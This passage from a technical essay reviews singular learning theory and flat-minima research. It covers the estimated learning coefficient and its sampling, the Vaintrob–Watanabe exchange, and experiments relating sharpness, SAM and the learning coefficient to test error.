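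The two units' large contributions nearly cancel, but the remainder is useful. Suppose the incoming weights are w + δ and w − δ, and the outgoing weights are 1/(2δ) and −1/(2δ). The pair then computes the difference between two almost equal outputs, divided by the distance between their incoming weights. As δ shrinks, this approaches the derivative of the unit's output with respect to w. For a smooth activation, neither unit can compute that function alone. The outgoing weights are ±50 when δ = 0.01 and ±500 when δ = 0.001.

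The loss exceeds its limiting value by an amount proportional to δ². The slope along the channel is proportional to δ³, because the smaller δ is, the further the outgoing weights have to move to reduce it by a given amount. Going from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.001 therefore makes the slope 1,000 times smaller. Over the same range, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which belongs to a direction across the channel, grows by a factor of 100. The channel gets flatter along its length and sharper across its width, so whether it counts as flat depends on which eigenvalue one uses.

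Gradient descent stalls before the end of the channel, when the largest eigenvalue reaches 2/η, the stability limit for step size η. Cutting the step size by a factor of 100 reduces δ at the stalling point by only a factor of 10. This point looks like a flat minimum with finite weights, but its position depends on the step size.

Martinelli and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on regression tasks from ordinary random starting weights. A substantial share ended in channels, and the share was larger when the target function was rougher. Training losses in the channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. The networks mostly had smooth activations, and it is still unknown how often channels occur in large models.

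Channels also depend on how the network is written down. With the outgoing weights as coordinates, the loss barely changes along the channel, and the best solution is infinitely far away. If δ is used as a coordinate instead, that solution is at δ = 0, where the loss has an ordinary quadratic minimum. The invariance of the LLC doesn't cover this change of variables, because no finite setting of the original weights corresponds to δ = 0.

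## What the estimated learning coefficient measures at real data sizes

The learning coefficient λ describes how the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the tolerated loss goes to zero. Nobody can follow a large network's volume to that limit with a finite dataset. Lau and colleagues sample parameters near those of a trained network and measure how much the training loss rises. Their estimate, λ̂, reflects the shape of the loss landscape at one small but finite tolerance, so it can differ a lot from λ.

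### From sampled losses to an estimate

The method starts from the trained weights w* and defines a probability distribution over nearby weights w:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² )

Here L_n is the training loss on n examples. The first term favours weights with low loss. The second pulls w back towards w* with strength γ, and replaces the small ball in the definition of the LLC. The factor β works like an inverse temperature. At β = 1 the data count in full, and a smaller β lets w move further into regions of higher loss. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n.

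To draw samples from this distribution, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is SGD with added noise. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = (s/2) [ −nβg + γ(w* − w) ] + noise

where s is the step size, g is the gradient of the loss on a random batch, and the noise is Gaussian with variance s in every weight. After discarding the early steps, they average the loss over the rest and compute

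λ̂ = nβ [ average sampled loss − L_n(w*) ]

With 10,000 examples, log n is 9.21 and nβ is 1,086. If the loss rises by 0.05 on average, λ̂ is about 54. A sampling step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, because the batch loss computed for the gradient is reused in the average.

The formula follows from the volume law. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε is cε^λ, and we ignore the pull towards the trained weights, the sampler visits excess loss ε with a frequency proportional to ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the mean by nβ gives λ, and the constant c cancels. In a regular model, every curved direction contributes ½ to λ, however steep it is. The choice of β comes from Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion, in which the average total loss at this temperature matches the leading terms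 of the free energy.

The sampler spends most of its time at an excess loss of around λ̂ log n / n, which is 0.05 in the example, so λ̂ measures how fast the volume shrinks around that tolerance. If the rate is still changing there, λ̂ has not reached λ.

In the two-weight model with target zero, the rate changes extremely slowly. Using the population loss, and keeping both weights between −1 and 1 instead of pulling them towards the origin, the estimate works out as

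λ̂ ≈ ½ − 2 / (3.93 + 2 log(nβ))

With 10,000 examples, the estimate λ̂ is 0.39, although λ is ½. Getting within 0.01 of ½ would take more than 10^44 examples. The logarithm in the volume law causes the gap. For the bowl a² + b² on the same square, 10,000 examples give a λ̂ of almost exactly 1, the true value.

### Sensitivity to the settings

The strength of the pull determines which directions count. In a direction with curvature h, the contribution to λ̂ is

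½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

In a quadratic bowl, a direction with curvature h adds close to ½ to λ̂ if h is well above γ/(nβ) and close to zero if h is well below it. With 10,000 examples, this threshold is about 0.0009 for γ = 1 and 0.09 for γ = 100. The Hessian eigenvalues of trained networks often shrink gradually without a clear gap, so changing γ can change λ̂ considerably. For a bowl, λ̂ is half of David MacKay's effective dimension, an older measure that counts each eigenvalue as a fraction between zero and one.

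The step size causes a different error. With s = 0.0001 and γ = 1, the sampler overstates the contribution of a direction with curvature 10 by 37%, and at a curvature of 40 it diverges. A smaller step fixes this but slows sampling in the shallow directions. Even at s = 0.0001, a direction constrained only by the pull takes about 20,000 steps to settle. One step size rarely suits a network whose curvatures span many orders of magnitude, which is why Lau and colleagues had to adjust the steps by hand in their rescaling test.

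In *From Global to Local* (2025), Rohan Hitchcock and Jesse Hoogland compared samplers for estimating the learning coefficient. They argued that the usual convergence proofs for such samplers rely on assumptions that degenerate landscapes probably violate, so they tested how well each sampler captured the geometry near a given set of weights. They found that SGLD with RMSProp, which takes shorter steps for weights whose recent gradients have been large, did best.

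The estimate λ̂ also depends on the starting point w*. If w* is not a minimum, the sampler may reach nearby points with lower loss, which reduces λ̂ and can make it negative.

### Checks against exact values

Checking the accuracy of λ̂ requires networks whose λ is known. Deep linear networks are the largest such class. They have several layers of weights but no rectifiers, so they compute a single matrix product, and their loss is a polynomial in the weights. Miki Aoyagi published their exact learning coefficients in 2024.

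In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) analyse a small network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs. The target depends on only one direction of the input, so one hidden unit would be enough. The network has 26 weights, and a regular model with that many would have a λ of 13. At three minima where the network computes the target exactly, the LLC is 7, 10.5 and 7. The values differ because the spare hidden unit can be switched off in different ways. Setting its three incoming weights to zero fixes fewer weights than setting its ten outgoing weights to zero, and the two leave different directions free.

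Lau and colleagues compared λ̂ with the exact values in deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, and the two agreed closely. The estimates were about as accurate at minima found by SGD as at exact minima of the population loss, although the researchers had worried about using the same data both to find the minimum and to measure the loss around it.

This is good evidence that the sampler works on large networks, but weaker evidence that it works on networks with non-linear units, whose exact λ is mostly unknown. Lau and colleagues say that λ̂ for an image network is useful mainly for comparing similar networks, such as ones trained with different batch sizes, because there is no true value to calibrate it against.

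The local learning coefficient is defined at a minimum of the population loss, so some networks have no theoretical value for it. For example, a network that has memorised random labels is at a minimum of the training loss only. The sampler still produces a number there, but it doesn't estimate Watanabe's λ at that point.

Exact learning coefficients are becoming available for more models. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, examines networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and extends the results to the softmax function. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial loss with two weights and rational coefficients, and suggests using the algorithm's results to calibrate samplers. It also finds that adding layers can lower λ in networks that reuse the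 same weights in every layer.

### Compression as a test

If λ̂ measures complexity, networks with a lower λ̂ should be easier to compress. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Einar Urdshals and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models. They compressed the models in several ways, including quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and factorisation, which replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones. λ̂ correlated closely, and in some cases linearly, with how far the models could be compressed.

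Description length gives a reason to expect this. Halving the tolerated loss adds λ bits to the description of the weights, so in a regular model, cutting the loss to a quarter takes one more bit per weight. Ordinary rounding achieves this, since an extra bit per weight halves the rounding errors and quarters the loss they cause. In a singular model, an ideal code would need less than one extra bit per weight, because some weights or combinations of weights hardly matter. Rounding every weight equally doesn't exploit this, so a real compression method may fall well short of the limit that λ suggests.

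Language models are also compressed at a finite tolerance, which allows the loss to change by far more than 10^−40. The correlation therefore supports λ̂ as a measure of how much precision the weights need at ordinary tolerances. It doesn't show that singularities are the reason, because a valley with many slightly curved directions would also be easy to compress.

### Vaintrob's network that learns zero

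Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician, thinks that λ̂ is a sound way to measure low-loss regions, but that it usually does not mainly reflect the geometry of a singularity. In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (2026), he argues that calling it an estimated learning coefficient is a mistake in almost all settings. He makes exceptions for models with only about 20 parameters, and for some linear and quadratic models with highly symmetric tasks. He accepts that free energy controls generalisation for Bayesian learners, and that networks which generalise well tend to have larger low-loss regions.

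The deep linear networks that Lau and colleagues used to validate λ̂ are close to the second exception, so agreement there doesn't answer him.

His example is a network with one input, 128 hidden units and one output:

f(x) = a₁ tanh(b₁x) + … + a₁₂₈ tanh(b₁₂₈x)

The network has 256 weights. The inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 1, and the target is zero for every input. Because tanh is smooth, the loss has none of the kinks that complicate ReLU networks. If all the output weights a are zero, the network computes zero whatever the input weights b are. This fixes 128 weights and leaves the other 128 free, which gives a λ of at most 64. Vaintrob took 64 to be the exact value.

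He then asked how many examples it would take for λ̂ to reach that value. To find out, he wrote f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family with one polynomial, or mode, of each degree k. For Gaussian inputs the modes are uncorrelated, so the loss is the sum of their squared coefficients. Only odd degrees appear because tanh is an odd function. For a network with random input weights between −1 and 1, the squared coefficients shrink quickly as k grows, roughly as e^(−π√k).

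Differences in loss much smaller than 1/n barely affect the posterior, so modes with e^(−π√k) below 1/n barely affect λ̂. Each of the other modes, which have k below (log n / π)², can add about ½ to λ̂. The ceilings below are rough because they ignore constant factors.

| Training examples | Highest visible degree | Visible modes | Ceiling on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 10^6 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
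| 10^9 | 43 | 22 | 11 |
| 10^12 | 77 | 39 | 19.5 |
| 10^22 | 259 | All that 128 units can fit | 64 |

So λ̂ could not reach 64 with fewer than about 10^22 examples. Vaintrob says the actual number required is higher, beyond the size of the visible universe. He sees this as good for learning, because a network that only has to output zero behaves as if it had few parameters.

Vaintrob also measured λ̂ by sampling at a range of values of n. The estimate grew roughly as (log n)², as the number of visible modes does. If that holds, the free energy grows as (log n)³ at these data sizes, whereas in Watanabe's formula it grows in proportion to log n. Vaintrob cautions that sampling at low temperatures is notoriously unreliable, and that he can prove the ceiling but not the (log n)² growth.

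Curvature does no better in this example. The whole Hessian is zero where all the weights are zero, so the curvature there is the same in every direction. Vaintrob instead proposes an effective theory, a physics term for a description that includes only what matters at a given scale. In such a theory, the relevant shape of the valley changes as more data reveal finer detail.

Vaintrob also argues that singularities are fragile. In the two-weight model, a small weight-decay penalty changes the loss from a²b² to, for example, a²b² + 0.000001(a² + b²). The minimum becomes a single point at the bottom of a bowl, and λ rises from ½ to 1. But λ̂ with 10,000 examples is still 0.39, because the penalty is too small to matter at that tolerance. This supports his claim that λ̂ doesn't depend on an exact singularity. It also gives a reason to study singular models, since the singular loss a²b² is a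 better guide to λ̂ here than the exact λ of the penalised loss.

Vaintrob would probably agree with that last point. He compares singularities to exact symmetries in physics, which are idealisations that helped physicists discover phase transitions, including in materials with no exact symmetry.

### The right limit for this network

The value of 64 was wrong. A commenter on the post pointed out that λ is much lower, and Watanabe emailed Vaintrob to say the same. Vaintrob accepted the correction and explained that he had misremembered a result.

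Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the exact formula for H hidden units with one input and one output:

λ = (H + q² + q) / (4q + 2), where q is √H rounded down

For 128 units, q is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. The formula assumes inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of along a bell curve, but the difference probably doesn't affect the exponent.

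The value is so low because the output is close to a polynomial in x when all the input weights b are small. The polynomial's coefficients are proportional to the sums Σab, Σab³, Σab⁵ and so on, and fewer of these sums are large enough to matter as the weights shrink. But shrinking 128 weights also reduces the available volume of parameter space. At the best compromise, 11 sums still matter and contribute ½ each, and the net effect of shrinking the weights adds the remaining 0.15.

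This greatly weakens the example. By the rough count in the table, the ceiling on λ̂ passes 5.65 at a realistic dataset size of a few million examples. λ̂ may not reach 5.65 at that size, but the count no longer rules it out.

Vaintrob replied that the basic problem remains, and he seems to be right for wider networks. With 10,000 hidden units, λ is 50, so at least 100 modes have to be visible, which takes about 10^19 examples by the same count. The commenter was willing to believe this without checking the mathematics, but noted that the argument depends on λ growing with width. In a linear version of the network, without tanh, λ is ½ at any width. Vaintrob agreed about linear networks and said some unusual activation functions would also give a low λ.

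Another commenter suggested that singular learning theorists had already dealt with the issue, citing work by Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet on how λ̂ depends on the modes in a model's data. Vaintrob liked the work but said it addressed a different problem. Chen and Murfet remove detail from the training signal and then study the geometry of the simplified loss, whereas he wants a theory in which the effective shape isn't purely geometric.

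The disagreement about λ̂ itself is small. Lau and colleagues also describe a measure called learning capacity as a version of the learning coefficient for finite n. If we read λ̂ that way, Vaintrob's objection applies to its name and to any argument that uses the exact λ of a large network to explain the network's behaviour on real data.

### Whether singularities matter in wide networks

Watanabe defends the importance of singularities by comparing two ways to train the same kind of tanh network on a target of zero plus noise. One fixes the input weights at random values and learns only the output weights, which makes the model regular. The other learns both layers, which makes it singular. With M inputs, N outputs and H hidden units, the expected Bayes generalisation errors for large n are

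- HN/(2n) when only the output weights are learned
- at most α H^(M/(M+1)) N^(1/(M+1)) / n when both layers are learned, where α depends only on M and approaches e/2, or about 1.36, for large M.

With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, the regular model's error is 500,000/n. The model that learns twice as many weights has an error of at most about 13,737/n, which is smaller by a factor of at least 36. This bound is less useful for a network with many inputs and a single output, where it is no lower than the regular model's error.

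For Vaintrob's network, the regular model has an error of 64/n and the singular model has an error of 5.65/n. His initial coefficient of 64 is correct if the input weights are fixed.

But the mode-counting argument also applies to the regular model. Watanabe's derivation shows that a mode with strength ν contributes only a fraction nν/(nν + 1) of its full share of the error. With a million examples and Gaussian inputs, only about 10 of the 128 modes would be visible, so the regular model's error would be nearer 5/n than 64/n. Most of the advantage from learning both layers would not yet appear at that sample size.

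The limit may be reached much sooner when there are many inputs. With 100 inputs there are 171,700 cubic terms, enough to keep 10,000 hidden units distinct without terms of very high degree. Watanabe's theorem still assumes that n is far larger than H, and it covers only the error from redundant units because the target is zero. For the rest of the error, he relies on older results showing that networks that learn both layers approximate smooth functions better.

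### A bound for ordinary training

Most of Watanabe's results are about Bayesian averages. Muta and Imaizumi prove two results that also apply to a single trained network. The first relates λ to the Hessian of the population loss. At any local minimum,

number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues ≤ 2λ

The proof changes coordinates so that the loss splits into a sum of squares, one for each curved direction, and a remainder that depends only on the other directions. With the squares alone, the learning coefficient would be half the number of curved directions, and the remainder can only increase it.

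Their second result bounds the error of any network within a distance δ of a global minimum:

population loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

Here L limits how fast the loss changes along the curved directions, B is the largest possible loss in that neighbourhood, C is a constant, and η is a margin that makes the bound hold with high probability. The number of parameters doesn't appear explicitly, so the bound can be the same for a small network and a much larger one.

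The assumptions are demanding. The model must be able to represent the best possible predictor, the loss must be analytic, and training must end close to a global minimum of the population loss. The gradients must also satisfy a condition that holds for the usual log-probability losses. The constant is also large, so with λ = 50 and L = B = 1, the square-root term falls to 0.1 only at about 92 million examples. The Cδ² term doesn't shrink with more data.

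The bound also doesn't show that λ measures complexity better than the Hessian does. Muta and Imaizumi first prove the bound using the number of non-zero Hessian eigenvalues, then replace that number with 2λ. Since 2λ is at least as large, the first version is at least as tight.

They also suggest using the first result in trained networks, where it is hard to decide which of the many tiny Hessian eigenvalues to treat as zero. The cut-off could be 2λ̂. In small networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, 2λ̂ was roughly an upper limit on the number of large eigenvalues. But the theorem guarantees this limit only for λ. With their settings of 1,024 inputs and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 0.001 counts as a non-zero eigenvalue but adds only about 0.06 to λ̂ instead of ½. Their sampler also ran for 2,500 steps, whereas a direction held back only by the pull would need about 6,700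 to settle under the update rule given earlier.

For ReLU networks, where the loss is not analytic and the theorem doesn't apply, the experiments did not clearly support the relation.

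## Whether flatness and the learning coefficient predict test error

Researchers have trained thousands of networks to see whether flatter minima, or a lower λ̂, go with lower test error. If the flatter networks in a large collection have lower test error, flatness is useful for choosing between networks of that kind. If λ̂ changes as one network trains, it may mark when the network learns something new. Neither result shows that flatness lowers test error, because a training setting such as the learning rate could affect both. To show that, an experimenter has to change flatness while keeping everything else about training the same, which has proved difficult.

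### A comparison of two thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. They stopped training when the training loss reached 0.01, so that no measure could succeed just by reflecting how well each network fitted the training data. They tested how well about 40 measures ranked the networks by generalisation gap. Repeats of the experiment, and a version with photographs of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000 networks and gave similar results.

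The score was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of networks, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The best sharpness measure scored 0.484, which means it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly by generalisation gap. This measure is the inverse of the size of the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%, with the change in each weight scaled to the weight's size. A similar measure without the scaling scored 0.400. The number of parameters scored −0.175. A well-known bound based on the norms of the layers scored −0.537, so networks with a worse bound tended to generalise better.

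A measure can get a fairly high τ by capturing the effect of a single setting. One that ranked networks correctly by depth and ordered networks of equal depth at random would have scored 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also computed τ among networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the results. On this stricter test, the depth measure scores 0.11, while the best sharpness measure scores 0.516. A measure equal to each network's true generalisation gap plus a random error of two percentage points would score 0.487.

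This is good evidence that sharpness predicts generalisation among such networks, but weaker evidence that sharpness is why they generalise, because the settings alone predict the gap about as well. The last column below gives the τ from ranking the networks by the setting alone, using rules of thumb such as "a higher learning rate is better".

| Setting that differs | τ for the best sharpness measure | τ for the setting itself |
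|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |

When networks differ only in learning rate, we learn little more from their sharpness than from the learning rate itself. A high learning rate might produce flat minima that generalise well because they are flat, or it might produce flatness and good generalisation separately, and the measurements would look the same either way. Dropout has a large effect on generalisation, but sharpness accounts for almost none of it.

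Jiang and colleagues tried to separate the two cases by testing how much a measure helps predict which of two networks generalises better when up to two of the settings are already known. In the least favourable case, the best sharpness measure removed 5.4% of the remaining uncertainty. This was more than the other measures in their main comparisons removed, and about as much as knowing the true generalisation gap with an error of five percentage points would remove. They call their method only a small step towards establishing causes.

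### Failures that averages hide

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to averaging a measure's error across situations. If a measure is right in 95 situations and always wrong in the other five, its average error is only 5%, but a theory that flatness causes generalisation has to explain those five. They compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR10 and the house-number photographs. Each situation was a change to one setting, such as going from two layers to three, with ten random seeds for each value of the setting.

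Every one of the 24 measures had at least one situation in which it was wrong for every pair. This standard may be too strict, since a single failure among thousands of situations could be a quirk. But many measures failed in most situations when depth changed. One PAC-Bayes flatness measure did well when networks went from three layers to four and failed completely when they went from four to five. Nearly all of its failures were on CIFAR10. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. For changes in learning rate, where the argument for flatness is strongest, measures based on the size of the weights did better than the flatness measures.

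Width was hard to judge because it barely affected generalisation. Only 328 of 4,000 changes in width changed it by more than the noise between seeds. Jiang and colleagues had not filtered out this noise, and most of their networks used dropout, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

Dziugaite and colleagues also explain how a measure can predict well without being a cause. A support vector machine is a linear classifier with the smallest weights that separate two classes by a fixed margin. The size of those weights gives a valid bound on its error, because classes that are hard to separate need larger weights. But doubling the weights after training changes no prediction, so their size reflects how hard the problem was rather than causing errors itself.

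Andriushchenko and colleagues extended the comparison to newer networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023). They used measures of sharpness that survive rescaling, so reparameterisation does not explain their results. Sharpness was clearly correlated with generalisation in some restricted groups, such as residual networks trained on CIFAR10 with one particular combination of data augmentations, but the correlation disappeared when they compared all their models together. For vision transformers, it was much weaker even within such groups. They advise against blanket statements that flatter minima generalise better, because the relationship depends on the data, the type of model, and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

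### Sharper networks that do better

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found cases where the sharper network performed better. They trained a residual network, ResNet18, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, which trains on the loss at a nearby uphill point. For each of ten seeds, every version started from the same weights and trained on the data in the same order.

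They measured relative flatness κ, which is larger at sharper minima, and the Fisher–Rao norm, which is based on how fast the loss changes when all the weights grow by the same proportion. These are the averages on CIFAR10, where the training accuracy is the test accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) | κ | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
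| Baseline | 72.0 | 100.0 | 35 | 0.03 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 100.0 | 60 | 0.07 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 100.0 | 75 | 0.11 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 100.0 | 89 | 0.13 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 99.0 | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 97.7 | 4,971 | 5.57 |

The flattest network had the worst test accuracy, and the most accurate network had a sharpness, κ, more than 140 times higher. Results were similar on CIFAR100, where κ rose from 32 for the baseline to 4,197 with augmentation and SAM, while test accuracy rose from 53.0% to 70.5%. Weight decay on its own made the minima sharper on both datasets without significantly improving accuracy, so sharper minima did not always come with better predictions.

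The pattern did not hold for pretrained networks on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset. SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and slightly lowered the Fisher–Rao norm. The most accurate networks, which used weight decay and SAM, reached 53.9% with a norm of 0.74, while augmentation alone gave 50.8% with a norm of 25.9.

Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, and that a good function may need to be complex. In a small supporting experiment, they trained networks to separate points on two concentric circles. As they moved the circles closer together, the trained networks became sharper, but they all still classified every test point correctly.

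Much of the difference on CIFAR10 can be explained more simply by differences in how closely the networks fit the training data. Suppose a classifier gives the right answer a probability of 1 − q, with q small. Its cross-entropy loss is then about q, and the curvature of the loss with respect to its scores is also proportional to q. If the weights and features stay the same size, a hundredfold fall in training loss therefore makes κ about a hundred times smaller, even though the network has only become more confident in the same answers.

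The baseline networks had a training loss of about 0.0001. The augmented networks got about 1% of their training images wrong. A wrong answer has a loss of at least 0.69, because the right class has a probability of at most one half, so the augmented networks' average training loss was at least 0.0069, or about 70 times the baseline's. Their κ was 84 times the baseline's. This comparison assumes that the training accuracy and κ refer to the same version of the images. With SAM alone, κ only about doubled, and a twofold difference in training loss would be enough to produce that rise.

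Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by stopping every network at the same loss. The networks whose weight decay helped them generalise were mostly flatter (τ = 0.741). The two studies used different measures and networks, but their results differ as one would expect if unequal training losses caused much of the apparent advantage of sharp minima.

Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks on randomly labelled images, then measured sharpness using the true labels. κ was 47 when every label was random and 34 when networks were trained on the true labels. By this measure, a network that had memorised noise was about a hundred times flatter than the best network in the table. The Fisher–Rao norm gave the opposite ranking, with 283 for the memorising network and 5.57 for the best one.

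The two measures give different results because the second derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the scores depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the label, so κ is low for any network that is confident on its training images, whether or not its answers are right. The Fisher–Rao norm uses the slope of the loss, which is steep when a confident answer is wrong. The norm distinguishes the memorising network because the experimenters supplied the correct labels.

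These experiments refute the practical rule that the flatter of two networks will predict better, at least when their training methods differ. They don't show whether the rule holds for networks with the same training loss. Mason-Williams and colleagues found a strong correlation between flatness and a small generalisation gap among networks trained without regularisation, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. They describe the causal relationship as unresolved.

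### Whether SAM works by lowering sharpness

SAM often improves test accuracy, but the improvement could come from something other than the flat regions it aims for.

Vardhan and colleagues describe a theoretical counterexample by Wen and colleagues (2023) in which some of the flattest networks do not generalise, which is one reason to doubt that flatness predicts test error. The counterexample uses a network with one hidden layer and biases on the XOR problem, where the inputs are lists of +1s and −1s.

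A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has ten entries, and every entry and label is +1 or −1. A ReLU unit takes the dot product of an input with one of the training inputs and subtracts 9. The dot product is 10 if the two match and at most 8 otherwise, so the unit outputs 1 on that training input and 0 on all others. A network with one such unit for each training example, weighted by that example's label, fits every training label and outputs 0 on every new input.

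This useless memorising network can be made as flat as any network that fits the data, if we measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian. On a training input, a unit with output s and outgoing weight a contributes s² + 11a² to the trace for that example, where 11 counts the ten input entries and the bias. This contribution is at least 2√11 × |a·s|. The products a·s must sum to a label of size 1, so the trace is at least 2√11, or about 6.6, for any network that fits. The memorising network reaches this minimum if we rescale each unit so that s² = 11a². Minimising the trace therefore gives no reason to prefer a network that has learned the rule, and if a training method finds one, something besides the trace must explain why.

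The example relies on inputs from a discrete set. Vardhan and colleagues say that their own guarantee for the flattest networks, which assumes Gaussian inputs, still holds when the network has biases.

The other reason for doubt is experimental. Mason-Williams and colleagues varied SAM's radius ρ, the distance it moves uphill, and kept the rest of the training the same.

| Radius ρ | Test accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) | κ |
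|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 72.0 | 100.0 | 35 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 58 |
| 0.025 | 77.4 | 100.0 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 4,156 |

The smallest SAM radius made the networks flatter and slightly more accurate. Larger radii made them sharper and more accurate still, until a radius of 0.5 stopped them from fitting the training data. The experiment supports the claim that SAM improved these networks, but it is evidence against the claim that SAM did so by lowering their final κ, since accuracy kept rising as κ rose.

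SAM could still work through some other kind of flatness. It directly controls the loss at one nearby point in the uphill direction, which κ does not measure. Flatness early in training might also matter more than flatness at the end. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that SAM makes networks robust in a few important directions even if they are sharp by broader measures. That is plausible, but supporting it would require a measure that falls as ρ rises and predicts the gain in accuracy.

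### Preventing a network from becoming flat

If flatness is necessary for generalisation, a network kept out of flat regions should not generalise. Ting Han and colleagues tested this in 2025 using grokking, in which a network memorises its training set but predicts well on new data only much later. This delay lets an experimenter interfere with generalisation while leaving the network's fit to the training data mostly intact.

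Mason-Williams and colleagues reported that preventing relative flatness from improving during training made it harder for the networks to leave the memorising phase. Han and colleagues concluded that flatness is necessary but neural collapse is not. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in training, in which the last hidden layer gives almost the same features to all images in a class.

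This kind of experiment can support a causal claim, but only if the intervention changed flatness alone. Han and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards sharpness, using the upper bound B on κ. B depends partly on a component of the final weights that doesn't affect predictions, so training can raise B by enlarging only that component. In five CIFAR10 runs where Opazo limited the rest of B, the norm of this component grew past 1,000.

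Opazo also kept B about 100 times higher than normal throughout training by changing only the part of the network that doesn't affect its predictions. In each of the five pairs of runs, both runs began to generalise at exactly the same time. A high B therefore does no harm by itself, and any harm must come from the extra term's effect on the rest of the network.

In Opazo's longer CIFAR10 runs, including the original term in the objective lowered test accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the term was removed, alongside a scheduled change to the optimiser. But to show that flatness is needed for generalisation in particular, the networks had to memorise their training images while losing at least ten points of test accuracy. None of the five runs met both conditions. Three memorised the images but lost less than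 ten points, and two lost enough accuracy but didn't memorise the images.

With a corrected version of B that ignores the useless part, one run in five met both conditions in one set of runs, and two in five did in another. On modular addition, a standard task for studying grokking, none of the runs that generalised with the original term met the criterion of a 3,000-step delay. Three runs had not generalised after 100,000 steps, so their delay is unknown. These results are compatible with flatness being necessary, but also with the extra term just making networks harder to train.

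### Lower λ̂ with higher learning rates and smaller batches

Lau and colleagues tested the estimated learning coefficient λ̂ by training ResNet18 on CIFAR10 and changing one setting at a time. They used five learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, seven batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, and ten values of momentum (how much each step continues the previous ones) from 0 to 0.9, with five seeds for each. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Most of the training losses were close to zero, so the loss alone did not separate the better networks from the worse ones.

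The direction of this result agrees with singular learning theory, in which a lower learning coefficient means a lower expected error when the loss is the same. But this is the same kind of evidence as the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, and it covers fewer settings. It shows that the learning rate affects both λ̂ and test accuracy, but not whether the change in λ̂ contributes to the gain in accuracy.

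The networks may also have differed in confidence. Training losses of 0.0001 and 0.000001 both look like zero on a plot, but the curvature can differ by a factor of 100. Lau and colleagues trained the networks for 30,000 steps at every learning rate, so those with a high rate had probably fitted their training data more closely, which by itself would lower λ̂. The batch-size result is less open to this objection because all those networks took 100,000 steps, so the ones with batches of 16 made only 32 passes through the data, compared with about 2,000 for batches of 1,024.

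It is also unclear how far λ̂ differs from ordinary curvature in these runs. The sampler took 3,000 very small steps, with a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, and used the last 300. In a quadratic bowl, that is too short for it to spread out along the shallow directions. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a direction of curvature h would add about

½ (1 − e^(−2.6h))

to λ̂. A direction with a curvature of 1 adds 0.46, close to the full ½. A direction with a curvature of 0.01 should add 0.49 if the sampler ran for long enough, but here it adds only 0.013. For shallow directions the formula is close to 1.3h, so their total contribution is about 1.3 times the sum of their Hessian eigenvalues. Since most eigenvalues in trained networks are small, λ̂ in this experiment may behave much like the trace of the Hessian. If so, it supports the flat-minima account about as much as it supports singular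 learning theory.

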